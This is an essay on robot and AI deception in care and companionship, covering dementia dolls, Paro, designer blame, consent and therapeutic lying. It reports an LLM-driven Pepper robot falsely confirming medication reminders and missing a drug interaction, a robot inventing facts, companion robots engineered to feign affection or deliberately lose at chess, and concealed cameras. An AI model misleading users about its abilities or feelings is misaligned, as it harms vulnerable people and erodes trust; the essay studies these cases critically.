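The dolls are the weakest of the three examples. Some care homes give people with dementia ordinary baby dolls, to bring back memories of parenthood and start conversations. Many residents believe that the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some give up their bed so that it can sleep. The toymaker hasn't deceived them, since it made the doll look like a baby so that children could pretend. The residents may simply be mistaken. If anyone is deceiving them, it is the staff, who hand over the doll, see what the resident believes and don't correct it, perhaps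 for good reasons. But the staff do this knowingly, so the example doesn't show that deception can happen without anyone being aware of it.

A patient who thinks the robot Paro loves her may simply be mistaken, or she may be the victim of functional or intended deception. To tell which, we need to know why the robot has the features that mislead her, and we can't learn that by watching her.

### What the designers knew

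How much we should blame designers depends on what they knew as well as what they wanted. Suppose a robot pet whimpers when someone leaves it on the floor. Its owner, an elderly man with mild dementia, decides it is lonely and stops going to his weekly lunch club to keep it company. The whimper could have come about in any of four ways.

1. The designers intended the belief. They wanted owners to think that the pet was lonely, because such owners renew their subscriptions. This is deception on both sides' definitions, and Sorell and Draper would agree that it is wrong. The designers are to blame for the false belief, and also for the missed lunches if they knew that owners might stay at home.
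2. They foresaw the belief but didn't intend it. They added the whimper so that nobody would trip over the robot. In trials, some people with dementia thought it was lonely, and the company sold it anyway. The designers are clearly to blame if a beep would have prevented as many falls, and less so if people ignore beeps.
3. They could have foreseen the belief but didn't notice the risk. They meant the whimper as a safety feature and never tried it on anyone with dementia. They are to blame for not checking, especially if they were selling the pet to care homes.
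4. They couldn't have foreseen the belief. The owner's late dog happened to whimper in exactly the same way, and he thinks that it has come back to him. Nobody is to blame for the design. But if his daughter writes to the company and it does nothing, it can no longer say that it didn't know.

The idea of deception that is "foreseen but not intended" comes from Matthias's *Robot lies in health care* (2015), which discusses users who know little about robots, such as children with toy robots. He argues that a machine that says "I love you" is necessarily involved in deception because it lacks the mental state those words express. The Sharkeys quote his phrase, but their own argument mostly concerns designers who should have foreseen a child's or patient's mistake. These designers were careless and may not have foreseen it, whereas those in Matthias's category knew about the problem and accepted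 it.

Designers' carelessness has become harder to excuse as evidence has grown that people treat even vacuum cleaners as characters. Babel and colleagues complain that roboticists often regard humanlike features as merely "nice to have" and don't acknowledge their "sin of omission". They count such design as deception even when it is unintentional, although they also define deception as a deliberate act. Perhaps they mean that designers choose humanlike features deliberately, whether or not they want to mislead anyone.

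Designers can also misuse the claim that they foresaw a false belief but didn't intend it. Moral philosophers have long applied the same distinction to a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for pain, knowing it may shorten the patient's life. Many think this differs morally from giving morphine to kill. But the defence works only if the bad effect isn't the means to the good one. Morphine meets this condition because it would relieve the pain even if the patient lived for years. The robot pet's whimper also meets it, since it prevents falls even if nobody thinks the pet is lonely.

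Paro may be different. According to *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, the therapeutic effects of such robots may depend on patients' illusions about them. If so, and the makers know it, they are using the false belief to produce the comfort and can't call that belief a side effect. The deception would then be intended, and they would have to defend it as helping the patient.

### Whose motives count

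Danaher considers it crucial, when judging any robotic deception, to ask his Cyrano question: whose motives do the robot's signals really serve? The play Cyrano de Bergerac has only one secret letter writer, but a robot can have a manufacturer, a software supplier, an owner and a remote operator, who want and know different things.

Suppose the cleaning robot's manufacturer gave it a camera to help it avoid furniture. The software supplier stores the video to improve its product and assumes that owners will tell their guests. The host bought the robot to clean and never read the terms. None of them is trying to deceive the guest, but the guest doesn't know that a company is keeping the video. Asking what each party knew or should have known, and what they could have changed, is more useful here than asking about their motives. The supplier could have stopped storing the video, the manufacturer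 could have added a recording light, and the host could have read the terms.

If the host did read them and kept quiet, they resemble Christian more than Cyrano. Christian doesn't write the letters, but he knows who does and benefits from Roxane's ignorance. A remote operator who follows instructions to answer as though the robot were autonomous is in a similar position, since they know the answer is false. The company that wrote the instructions deserves more of the blame, particularly if operators who refuse lose their jobs.

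Marketers can mislead people about a robot that was not designed to deceive. The Sharkeys mention that the toy robot Cozmo was described as having "real emotions". Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Promises, Promises*, found that social robots vary widely in how, and how much, they communicate their intelligent features and supposed benefits. A designer who added an expressive face for fun may therefore have contributed little to what customers believe.

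The Sharkeys are less consistent about users. They doubt that people have much choice about anthropomorphizing a robot that seems needy, but conclude that users, developers and marketers can all share responsibility. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) also draws attention to the part users may play in their own deception. It helps to distinguish a robot's users from its buyers, because a care home that gives Paro to a resident has chosen the robot and can learn what it does, while a resident with dementia may be unable to do either. In a survey described in AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), participants tended to blame developers or owners for deceptions they found unacceptable.

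The Sharkeys deny that a robot can be responsible, because even an autonomous robot does only what people have programmed or trained it to do. Ronald Arkin and colleagues described robots in one experiment as deceiving an observer about their route, but the Sharkeys point out that a programmer had coded the behaviour by hand. They make a similar argument about a 2007 study by Dario Floreano and colleagues, in which robots evolved the ability to send deceptive signals to other robots. People designed the evolutionary process and the goal it optimised, even though they did not program the signals directly.

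The fact that people are always involved isn't quite enough to clear robots of blame. Parents and teachers shape children too, and we eventually hold the children responsible for what they do. Danaher allows that a sophisticated robot might learn deceptive goals of its own. A better reason not to blame present robots is that blaming them would achieve little, since they can't compensate anyone, and would give companies an excuse. Even if a future robot could be responsible for a lie, the company would still have to answer for selling a robot that lies.

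### False statements that nobody wrote

Many robots now talk using language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Nobody can read everything these robots will say before they are sold, the way programmers could with older robots that followed a script.

Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024), in *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns*, tested a commercial app for elderly care on Pepper, a humanoid robot from Softbank Robotics. The app sent people's words to OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Pepper spoke the replies. The app couldn't set medication reminders. Four testers asked for them in German, sometimes directly and sometimes during a longer conversation, and in 210 of the 218 completed conversations the robot confirmed that it had set one. It brought up medication reminders itself in 26 of the 30 runs of a guided conversation that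 began with a question such as "Who are you?" In 28 conversations it also agreed to remind someone to take ibuprofen together with torasemide, without warning that the two drugs interact dangerously.

They describe this as a kind of betrayal in Danaher's sense, which stretches his account, since Pepper claimed an ability it didn't have rather than concealing one it had. It also isn't clear that the false promise served anyone's ulterior purpose. The app's developer wanted to sell software that relieved nursing staff, and a robot that forgets people's pills would hurt sales once customers found out.

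A robot can say something false that nobody specifically intended, even when someone asked it to make things up. *See You Later, Alligator* (2025) studied small talk between people and a robot arm. The researchers gave the model some fun facts about the robot and told it to generate more. When a participant asked whether it was the robot they saw when walking past an archway, it answered, "Yes, that's likely me. I'm often around here," though it had no information about the place. The researchers hadn't written this answer, but anyone who tells a model to make up facts about a robot can foresee that some will be false. The researchers now advise others to get ethical approval for possible deception and to debrief participants afterwards.

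Leaving information out of a robot's prompt can have the same result. In *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026) examined the prompts for ten research robots that used language models. Ninety per cent gave the robot an identity, but none specified what the robot could and couldn't do, and none disclosed to users that it ran on a language model. If a prompt describes a robot only as a friendly care robot, the model has no information about whether the robot can set reminders. The robot may tell users that it can, because many care robots can.

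### Deception without a deceiver

Whether Pepper's false promises were deception depends on the definition, and researchers who study language models disagree about that as much as the Sharkeys do with Sorell and Draper. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) goes further, saying that an agent with no beliefs "can't really mislead". On these views, calling the promises deception would require showing that the model thought it couldn't set reminders. In preliminary tests, ChatGPT declined the same request in English and accepted it in German. It is more likely that the model had no settled view than that it knew the truth and concealed it from German speakers.

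Other researchers avoid the question of intent with functional definitions. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows one from the study of animals, because it is still unclear whether attributing intentions to language models is useful. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change what the receiver does in the signaller's favour. Pepper meets the first part of this test, because a nurse who believes its promise may not set an alarm. But it is hard to say who the signaller is or what it gains. Pepper's promises look like "hallucination", a model's habit of producing baseless content, which the survey excludes because the signaller gains nothing from it.

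*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, drops the requirement of gain. It treats deception as material misrepresentation, on the grounds that nobody can identify intent from a transcript. It explicitly includes false statements about a system's own capabilities, so Pepper's promises clearly qualify. This definition suits auditors, who need to find such statements and can compare them with what the system can do. But it comes close to calling every important falsehood a deception, and so no longer distinguishes the butterfly from the crooked stick.

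Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like deceit, but the system didn't choose the denial in order to mislead anyone. He suggests testing whether a model's preference for a false answer grows when the falsehood brings an advantage. In experiments on two families of models, he found deceptive-looking behaviour that didn't come from a deceptive mechanism, but also that what the listener knew could affect a model's preference for deceiving them.

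One could test Pepper in a similar way. The app did offer games. If the robot denied this as readily as it claimed to set reminders, it would just be unreliable about its own abilities. If it made false claims mainly when they kept people talking, functional deception would be a better description.

Functional deception of that kind could easily develop in a companion robot. Suppose that a company adjusts its robot's language model to lengthen conversations, and the robot starts telling owners that it missed them while they were out. Nobody wrote or thought of this line, but the robot says it because owners who believe it talk for longer, just as the butterfly has its markings because they fool birds. Klenk's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) describes such influence as unintended but not accidental, and gives the example of YouTube's recommendations, which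 aim to maximise engagement. Noggle's account of manipulation, which Werner examines in detail in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024), requires an agent who intentionally influences someone. It would therefore apply only if the company knew what the robot was doing and let it continue.

Functional accounts therefore work well for the robot that says it missed its owner, but badly for Pepper's reminders. They also leave open who is to blame. Shkolnikov compares a model to someone who reads out a misleading script, and argues that even a model with a deceptive mechanism may have got its strategy from its training or its prompt. This is a reason to look at the people who trained or prompted it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) warns that it may become unclear how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users, but holds that the technology doesn't eliminate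 that responsibility.

In Pepper's case, responsibility is fairly clear. Softbank paused production in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could hardly have foreseen what the robot would say. OpenAI didn't know what Pepper could do, but its own chatbot made the same false promise in German, which OpenAI could have discovered by testing. The app's developer bears the most responsibility, because it sold the software for use with frail people and could have found the problem by asking for a reminder and waiting two hours. After Ranisch and Haltaufderheide told the developer about their results, it could foresee further false promises. So could a care home that notices the reminders never come and still leaves the robot with its residents.

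## What changes when the person knows

A person who learns the truth about one property of a robot may still be wrong about or unaware of others. A care home resident who learns that Pepper can't set reminders is no longer deceived about that, but she may still think it is fond of her, and she may not know that the app sends her words to another company.

### Four things a person can know

A person may know

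- that the robot is a machine,
- that a particular display, such as its affection, is false,
- that it has a particular hidden property, such as a camera or a remote operator,
- that someone designed it to influence them.

People can know any one of these without knowing the others. Sony's robot dog AIBO had a plastic body and a mechanical gait, so hardly anyone could have mistaken it for a real dog. But *The March of the Robot Dogs* (Sparrow, 2002) quotes promotional material that called it "a true companion with real emotions and instincts." An owner could know that AIBO was a machine and still believe this. AIBO was supposed to mature through its owner's attention, but Sony also offered a memory card that made it an adult at once. Anyone who used the card had good reason to doubt that love had anything to do with AIBO's growing up. A visitor could know all this and not know that AIBO had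 a camera in its nose.

Sætra (2020), in *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI*, imagines a companion robot with superhuman chess skills. Its makers have programmed it to play slightly worse than its owner, and to act frustrated and awed when it loses. An owner who realises that the awe is fake may still think she is the better player. If she then discovers how well the robot can play, she might suppose that the designers were being kind, when they wanted her to keep paying for games. Conversely, a man who assumes that every gadget is designed to hook him may not know which features do it, or whether this robot is recording him.

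Knowing that a robot is a machine can also lead people to assume, wrongly, that no human is listening. Someone who confides in a robot because it isn't a person, as Jonathan in the nursing home wanted to, has no reason to suspect a remote operator.

A person who knows that a robot hides or falsely displays a property is no longer deceived about that property, but can still be deceived about others. The robot may also still influence them, since people sometimes give in to manipulation that they see through. For example, a daughter may recognize that her mother is making her feel guilty to get her way, and still give in.

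### Full and partial deception

Sætra classifies deception by what happens in the person rather than by what the robot signals. In full deception, the person believes, consciously and subconsciously, that the robot is a human, an animal or something else it isn't. In *First, They Came for the Old and Demented*, Sætra (2020) mentions an old man, filmed by reporters in a care home, who was convinced that the robot Paro was a real animal. When a reporter suggested otherwise, he comforted Paro. In partial deception, the person would say, if asked, that the robot is a machine, but can't help reacting to it as if it were alive.

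Such reactions are easy to produce. Sætra cites an experiment by Melissa Bateson and colleagues in which people gave three times as much to a shared coffee fund when a poster of a pair of eyes hung on the wall. He also describes a robot in a Finnish library that people stopped abusing after the company gave it googly eyes. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), participants watched videos of people mistreating robots. They often responded to a six-legged "spider" by assessing what it could do, though some also felt sorry for it. When the robot was humanoid, they saw the mistreatment as bullying and frequently compared the robot to a defenceless animal or child.

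*It was Tragic* (2025) asked people to describe their experience with a robotic arm that switched off in front of them. When the switching-off movement had not been specially designed, most participants used words such as "lifeless," "dead" or "dying." Participants rated the arm somewhat more likeable when the movement was designed, at an average of 3.84 against 3.49.

It is less clear that these people were deceived. We also call a phone "dead", and presumably nobody who paid for their coffee thought the poster could see them. Sætra points out that subconscious reactions aren't voluntary, so we can't dismiss them all as self-deception. That is a reason not to blame users, but it doesn't show that they have a false belief, since people jump at a loud noise in a film without believing they are in danger.

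"Partial deception" is a better description when people's reaction to a robot's display stops them from using what they know. Suppose a man knows that a robot keeps filming when it averts its eyes. He might still relax when it does, and get changed in front of it. If asked, he would have said the camera was on, but the gesture led him to act as if he didn't know.

Sætra's two categories also leave out a woman who knows that Paro is a machine but thinks it enjoys her company. She isn't fully deceived, and her mistake isn't subconscious, since she would tell anyone who asked that Paro likes her. Reminding her that Paro is a robot won't correct that mistake.

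### Whether telling people makes a difference

One experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) used videos to tell participants either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't. Those who saw the "no mind" video were much less interested in having a robot as a social companion (an average of 1.87 against 3.50). They also expected to be less comfortable in shops and restaurants with robot staff. Fewer of them chose a pro-robot organisation to receive a donation (40% against 50%), but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

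So information can change what people want from robots. But participants found the speaker in the "no mind" video more convincing and knowledgeable, which may have exaggerated the difference. The comparison also doesn't show whether one video put people off robots or the other made robots more attractive.

Knowing that they are dealing with a machine can also affect whether people cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Sætra reports that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that bots got more cooperation in such games when they didn't tell human players they were bots.

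Both results concern deliberate choices, such as whether to want a companion or trust a partner. Reactions in the moment may be harder to change. The children who met the robot Cog went back to competing for its attention minutes after its developer had shown them how it worked. This fits Sætra's expectation that awareness will reduce deception only "somewhat", by helping people resist it and by affecting which robots they buy. But the studies used different people, machines and measures, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds, a notice on the box would affect whether people buy a robot more than how they react to it at home, which matters for whether designers should have to give periodic reminders.

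None of the participants in these experiments were told that a human was operating the robot remotely. Hearing that might well affect people more than hearing that a robot has no feelings, because they would learn that someone else is present.

### Performances and stage magic

People who know that a robot's feelings are a show and enjoy it anyway are perhaps more like an audience than victims. In 1993 the software designer Bruce Tognazzini compared computer interface designers to stage magicians. He thought the illusions in an interface were acceptable if its designers were honest about them. A magician plays a character with supernatural powers but doesn't claim to have any outside the theatre.

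Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, finds this attractive but thinks it divides reality from illusion too sharply. Someone playing Pokémon Go crosses a real street to look for an imaginary creature, and experiences this as one game, not as a real world plus a fake one. Coeckelbergh suggests treating a robot's displays as a performance that the designer and the user create together, with the machine also playing a part, and asking whether the performance is good for the people in it rather than whether the robot's feelings are real. Because users help create the performance, they share responsibility for it.

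This fairly describes a woman who comes home every evening, greets her robot dog and asks about its day, knowing that it feels nothing. The performance depends on her taking part, and she isn't fooled by it.

The comparison with stage magic works when the user knows what a theatre audience knows. The audience knows that the magician has no magical powers, that what they seem to see is false, that he is hiding something, and that he is trying to mislead them. They have agreed not to know how he does the trick, and they can go home afterwards.

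Robots often fail to meet the conditions that make a magician's deception acceptable. Sony claimed that AIBO had "real emotions", which was like a magician insisting outside the theatre that he really can fly. A companion robot may also perform in someone's home every day for years, including in front of guests who never agreed to the performance. The comparison with magic fails most clearly for concealed sensors, because people who agree to be fooled by a performance haven't agreed to secret data collection.

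Coeckelbergh's account also has trouble with concealed sensors. He regards the company that wants the user's data as giving another performance, and he could say that this performance conflicts with the user's story of companionship. But users can't take part in creating a performance they don't know about. And to notice the conflict, someone must first establish that the robot is really recording, which requires the distinction between real and apparent properties that Coeckelbergh wants to do without. He does acknowledge that some people have more power to deceive than others.

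Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, tested a robot whose deception was meant to be obvious and fun. Turkish ice cream vendors hold out a cone on a long rod and repeatedly pull it away before letting the customer take it. The researchers gave a robot arm a 55-centimetre rod and programmed it to do five tricks, such as twisting the cone away from the customer's hand. They recruited 91 people and lost one person's data. Each participant received the cone once in the ordinary way and once with the tricks, in random order, and rated the robot after each handover.

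The table shows some of the results. Effect sizes are partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in ratings the type of handover accounts for. By convention, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 is a large one.

| Rating | Higher for | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptiveness | Tricks | 0.52 |
| Pleasure | Tricks | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Tricks | 0.42 |
| The robot's competence | Tricks | 0.06 |
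| The participant's own competence | Ordinary handover | 0.62 |
| Reliability | Ordinary handover | 0.50 |
| Perceived safety | Ordinary handover | 0.50 |
| Transparency | Ordinary handover | 0.36 |
| Benevolence | Ordinary handover | 0.27 |
| Ethics | Ordinary handover | 0.15 |

People enjoyed the tricks but trusted the robot less. Three groups saw the tricks for different lengths of time, but their ratings did not differ significantly. The group with the longest routine would have paid more for ice cream with the tricks than without ($9.87 versus $4.59), while the other groups showed no clear difference.

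The researchers hadn't told participants to expect any tricks, so the study doesn't show what difference it makes to know beforehand. The robot falsely displayed an intention to hand over the cone, and most participants must have realised this after reaching for the cone and missing a few times. The results suggest that people can enjoy a deception they have seen through, but that seeing through it doesn't preserve their trust.

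People may have lost some of their trust in the robot for reasons that had little to do with deception. A robot that keeps moving the cone away is less reliable at delivering ice cream, and a rod swinging close to a person's hand may feel dangerous even without any deception. The lower ratings for ethics and benevolence are harder to explain this way.

### The duty to see the world accurately

Sparrow would object to the woman who greets her robot dog, even though she knows what it is. His argument has five steps.

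1. An animal's companionship is valuable because the animal has experiences of its own and can share ours.
2. For the foreseeable future, robots will have no experiences.
3. People could love a robot pet as they love a real one only if they believed that it loved them back.
4. Someone who knows that it is a robot and still loves it in this way must therefore have a mistaken belief at a subconscious level.
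5. We have a duty to ourselves to avoid delusion and see the world correctly. The duty may be weak, but it applies when a delusion leads us to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.

Sparrow admits that some self-deception is useful. For example, people perform better at various tasks when they overrate their abilities. He has no objection to robots as toys. He thinks it "over-dramatic" to call the owner unethical, and instead calls designers unethical if they intend the delusion. He says it may also be unethical to sell a robot when the delusion is foreseeable. To support his argument, he imagines connecting our grandparents to a virtual reality machine that convinces them they are dancing and skiing while they lie in a drab nursing home. He thinks few people would accept this, even if the grandparents became willing participants.

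Danaher would reject the second step if a robot's behaviour were rich and consistent enough. But someone who is sure that robots feel nothing can still reject the third, since parents love newborn babies who can't yet love them, and people love the dead.

The fourth step conflicts with what we know about fiction. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* uses research on emotions about fictional characters to argue that feelings for robot pets need not be sentimental. A reader can weep for Anna Karenina without believing, at any level, that she existed. Sparrow could reply that novels end and that readers don't arrange their days around Anna's needs. But a reader who did would be wasting time without holding any false belief, so the problem would be that the relationship is worthless, not that the reader is deluded.

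Sparrow's fourth step also makes it impossible for an owner to defend herself, because whatever she says she knows about her robot, he can treat her affection as evidence that she doesn't really know it. Sætra reports that Turkle and her colleagues met older people who loved Paro and didn't seem to care whether it was real. Taking them at their word is simpler than attributing a hidden belief to them.

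Sparrow still gives self-deception a role in *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, where he argues that cruelty to a robot can reveal a real vice but "kindness" to one deserves no praise. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *How Should We Treat Pet Robots?*, also list self-deception as a concern, but recommend that people enjoy their pet robots while being slow to change what they value most. That advice preserves the most plausible part of Sparrow's argument. A woman who skips her sister's birthday to stay with her robot dog has made a mistake about what matters, even if she knows in detail how the robot works.

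### Young children and people with dementia

Someone who is unable to see the world accurately has no duty to do so. The man who comforted Paro wasn't neglecting a duty, so any fault lies with the people who made the robot or gave it to him.

Sætra considers young children and people with dementia the easiest to deceive fully, but notes that children usually grow up and find out. They can also learn to ask the right questions. Lupetti and Van Mechelen (2022), in *Promoting Children's Critical Thinking Towards Robotics through Robot Deception*, worked with a class of twenty children aged 8 and 9 in Turin. An educator pretended to have found a small robot called Shybo near the school and asked the children to help bring it home. The researchers used this deception to get the children to examine the robot, guess what it could do and argue about it. From observations and transcripts, they report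 rich discussions in which the children disagreed about what robots are and what they can do.

This suggests that children of that age can question a robot's displays when adults encourage them to. A study of one class can't show whether the pretence taught them more than an honest explanation would have. The main falsehood, that the robot was lost, came from the educator, not the robot.

With dementia, awareness can come and go. A resident might call Paro a toy at breakfast and worry in the evening that nobody has fed it. Staff can't assume from what she said at breakfast that she will know what Paro is for the rest of the day. Explaining it once isn't enough, and explaining it every evening may upset her each time. If she keeps stroking Paro while calling it a toy, her pleasure doesn't depend on mistaking it for an animal, but if she loses interest whenever she remembers what it is, it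 probably does.

Hidden properties are different. If a person forgets that a robot has a microphone, she can't guard against it, so someone else has to do that for her.

### Consent in advance and by relatives

Suppose a woman with early dementia writes that she would like a robot seal later on, even if she comes to think it is alive. Like someone buying a ticket for a magic show, she is agreeing to an illusion in advance, but she will have forgotten that it is an illusion by the time it happens. Sætra discusses a similar case, Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people whatever experiences they want. In Sætra's version, they forget that they chose to enter it.

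Because she consented, no one can complain that she was tricked against her will. But her consent doesn't make her aware that the seal is a robot while she is stroking it. If staff intentionally led her to think it was alive, they would still be deceiving her under the traditional definition, even though she had agreed to it earlier. Sparrow would still object despite her permission, given his view of the willing grandparents.

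Her wishes may also change. Sætra borrows Isaiah Berlin's distinction between the empirical self, the person as she is now, and the authentic self, closer to what she has been or could be. Carers who consider only the empirical self can justify almost anything that keeps her content, while those who appeal to the authentic self can overrule what she plainly wants today. A reasonable compromise is to treat advance consent as permission that she can withdraw through her behaviour. If she pushes the seal away or lies awake worrying about it, her earlier consent no longer justifies leaving it on her bed.

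An advance refusal is harder to handle. A man may have written that he never wanted to be "fooled by a toy", but now reach for Paro whenever he sees it. Staff could let him hold it but refer to it as a toy. This would respect his reason for refusing as far as possible without taking away something he enjoys.

A relative can learn what the patient can't. A son can find out whether the robot seal has a microphone, who receives the recordings and what the company hopes to sell. He can use this to help protect his mother, but she still doesn't know it herself. His interests may also differ from hers, for instance if the seal makes him feel better about visiting less. Parents similarly consent for their children, as they did in Turin, but children can later learn the truth and tell their parents what they think of it.

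Sætra cites studies in which carers and relatives described giving dolls to people with dementia as "demeaning, patronizing and inappropriate." He replies that if the patient is happy, ethical principles should decide the matter, not the opinions of people who aren't directly involved. By that reasoning, a relative's approval isn't enough to justify using a robot either.

Consent covers only what the person giving it knew about. A woman who agreed to a robot seal that moves and squeaks, or a son who agreed for her, hasn't agreed to a microphone that the manufacturer switches on in a later update. Neither of them can consent for the resident in the next bed, whom the microphone could also record.

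## Whether a benefit to the person can justify it

Carers often mislead people with dementia for the patients' own good. If a woman asks where her dead mother is, a carer might answer "they'll come tomorrow." *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) gives this as an example of "therapeutic lying", or lying for the benefit of the person receiving care. If a carer may do this, perhaps a robot may too, and perhaps it may also mislead patients about itself.

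### Ends that outweigh truthfulness

Bridewell and Isaac think the ulterior motive behind a deception can be good enough to outweigh truthfulness, and Danaher reports that they want robots to deceive us in such cases. In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, Isaac imagined a murderer who demands that a robot tell him where his intended victim is. The robot might send him the wrong way if it can lie, but otherwise it can only keep quiet.

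Bridewell applied the argument to robots' displays of emotion. He thinks robots that work as guides, nurses or teammates will need to show emotions to communicate well. He called such displays deceptive because it is still an open question whether robots can have emotions, but that implies only that the displays might be deceptive.

The murderer example shows that truthfulness can't be an absolute rule, but it has little in common with deception in a care home, because the robot misleads a wrongdoer about the outside world to save someone else and has no time to find another way. Isaac's other example is closer to hiding a property. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, knows the secret purpose of its crew's mission and ends up killing crew members. Isaac suggests that a HAL able to deceive could instead have kept the secret from them, but the secret served the mission's planners,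 not the crew.

Bridewell also said that "we are never forced to believe what we are told", because we can evaluate a statement's source, context and content. This argument is reasonable for someone buying a car, but a person with dementia may be unable to make that evaluation. And if no one has mentioned a camera, there is no statement to evaluate.

### Whose benefit

The roboticists Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin make the question of who benefits part of their classification. Their taxonomy, first proposed in *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (Shim, 2013), has three dimensions:

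- whom the robot deceives, which can be a human or something nonhuman, such as an animal or another robot,
- whose benefit the deception serves, the robot's own ("self-oriented") or that of whoever it deceives ("other-oriented"),
- how the robot deceives, either physically, through its body, as with camouflage, or through its behaviour.

Each dimension has two options, so there are eight types. A robot that averts its eyes while filming for its manufacturer deceives a human through its behaviour. This deception is self-oriented if we count the manufacturer's benefit as the robot's.

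Shim and Arkin (2016), in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, argue that social robots should deceive people only for the deceived person's benefit. Wagner and Arkin had earlier defined deception, in *Acting Deceptively*, as false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. That definition suited their example of a military robot hiding from enemy soldiers, but it left little room for deception that benefits the deceived person, such as a nurse's comforting lie.

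People can easily label a deception as other-oriented without good reason. The taxonomy gives that label to a robot sheepdog that deceives sheep to control the flock. The farmer clearly benefits, but it is less clear that the sheep do.

Shim and Arkin also tested whether a robot's deception could help older people. They asked 34 people, aged 69 on average, to sort pills into weekly organisers while answering ten memory questions. A small humanoid robot reacted to each answer with a happy or disappointed gesture. For half the participants, the robot made the happy gesture after an average of about two wrong answers each.

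These participants reported less frustration, time pressure and effort, but they didn't do better. They averaged 5.33 correct answers, against 6.6 in the group given honest feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The frustration result was barely statistically significant, and it was one of six ratings. Feeling better is still a benefit, but false praise could hide a failing memory from someone who needs to know. The robot mainly misled people about their answers, though its apparent pleasure may have mattered too. One participant wrote of "wanting to please the robot", which they had not felt with a computer monitor.

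### Matthias's four conditions

Matthias gives four conditions that a robot's deception must meet to be morally permissible. He bases them on an analysis of trust, autonomy and how deceptive behaviour erodes trust. Cox and colleagues summarise the conditions as follows, and his three concerns suggest a reason for each.

1. The deception is always in the patient's best interests. Patients rely on carers to act for them, so a deception that serves someone else abuses their trust.
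2. It increases the patient's autonomy. Being misled usually makes it harder to run one's own life, so the deception has to give back more control than it takes away. One physical therapy robot showed patients that they were using less force than they really were, which led them to push harder. This could meet the condition if it helped them regain the use of an arm.
3. It doesn't lead to harm. Without this condition, carers could excuse an injury by pointing to some larger gain. Harm can also come from a comforting display. According to *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robotic coaches for older adults, some older people may fear that their robot will forget them while they are away from home.
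4. It is transparent. If people have no way of finding out when robots deceive them, they have reason to distrust robots that are honest.

The fourth condition sounds contradictory, since a deception usually fails if its target can see through it. It makes more sense if it means that the patient could find out about the deception but nobody keeps reminding them of it, or that other people know about it and can object.

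The second condition is very hard to meet. Telling a woman that her dead mother will come tomorrow may calm her, but it doesn't give her any more control over her life. If robots had to meet this condition, they couldn't tell many of the lies that human carers tell now.

### A care robot that hides its monitoring

Suppose a woman with dementia lives alone with a care robot. It fetches things, talks to her, and uses a camera to detect falls and alert her daughter. Whenever someone explains the camera, she becomes frightened and throws a towel over the robot, blocking the camera. An hour later she has forgotten the explanation. Her daughter has the supplier disable the recording light and program the robot to say that it helps around the house if her mother asks what it does.

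A benefit test weighs the benefits to the woman of hiding the camera against the harms to her. She avoids repeated frights, and if she falls, help can come in minutes instead of the next morning. But she loses privacy, and she may find out that the camera was hidden from her. If she falls often, hiding the camera probably passes the test. However, the same test could allow the daughter to hide it from a mother without dementia who fell just as often and was unlikely to notice the lens.

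Matthias's conditions are harder to apply. Hiding the camera is probably in the woman's interests. It takes away her say over who watches her, but if the alternative is a nursing home, it could increase her autonomy overall by letting her go on deciding when to get up and whom to let in. It may also do no harm if the robot keeps only recordings of falls. The main difficulty is transparency, because her daughter knows about the camera but the woman doesn't, and disabling the light makes it harder for her to find out.

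The result of a respect-for-autonomy test depends on what she has decided, or would decide, about being watched. Lancaster (2023), in *Care robots in residential homes for elderly people*, argues that robots and human nurses must get patients' consent before providing care. Failing to ask can reduce a patient's dignity, and Lancaster thinks these reductions can add up to something devastating.

The benefit test counts the woman's fear as a harm that silence prevents, but under the autonomy test the reason for her fear matters. If she is frightened because she doesn't want anyone watching her, silence only stops her from objecting while the camera keeps watching. If she is frightened because the explanation led her to believe, falsely, that the police are spying on her, sparing her that belief is easier to reconcile with respect for her wishes.

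The table applies the tests to three versions of the case. In all of them, the monitoring makes her safer.

| Her situation | Benefit test | Matthias's conditions | Respect for autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She understands the monitoring and refuses it | May permit hiding it | Forbid it, because it overrides her choice and isn't transparent to her | Forbids it |
| She agreed to it before she became ill, and now panics when reminded | Permits hiding it | Probably permit it, if her earlier knowledge counts as transparency | Permits it within the limits of what she agreed to, unless her panic is a refusal |
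| She can't understand it and never said what she wanted | Permits hiding it | Unclear, because only other people know | Depends on what those who know her think she would want |

The benefit test gives the wrong answer in the first version, because adults who understand the risk of falling are entitled to refuse an alarm, and they would lose that right if others could secretly install one whenever it was good for them. The autonomy test is least helpful in the third version, because her relatives may have to guess what she would want. It is then reasonable to consider her welfare, since doing so overrides no decision she has expressed.

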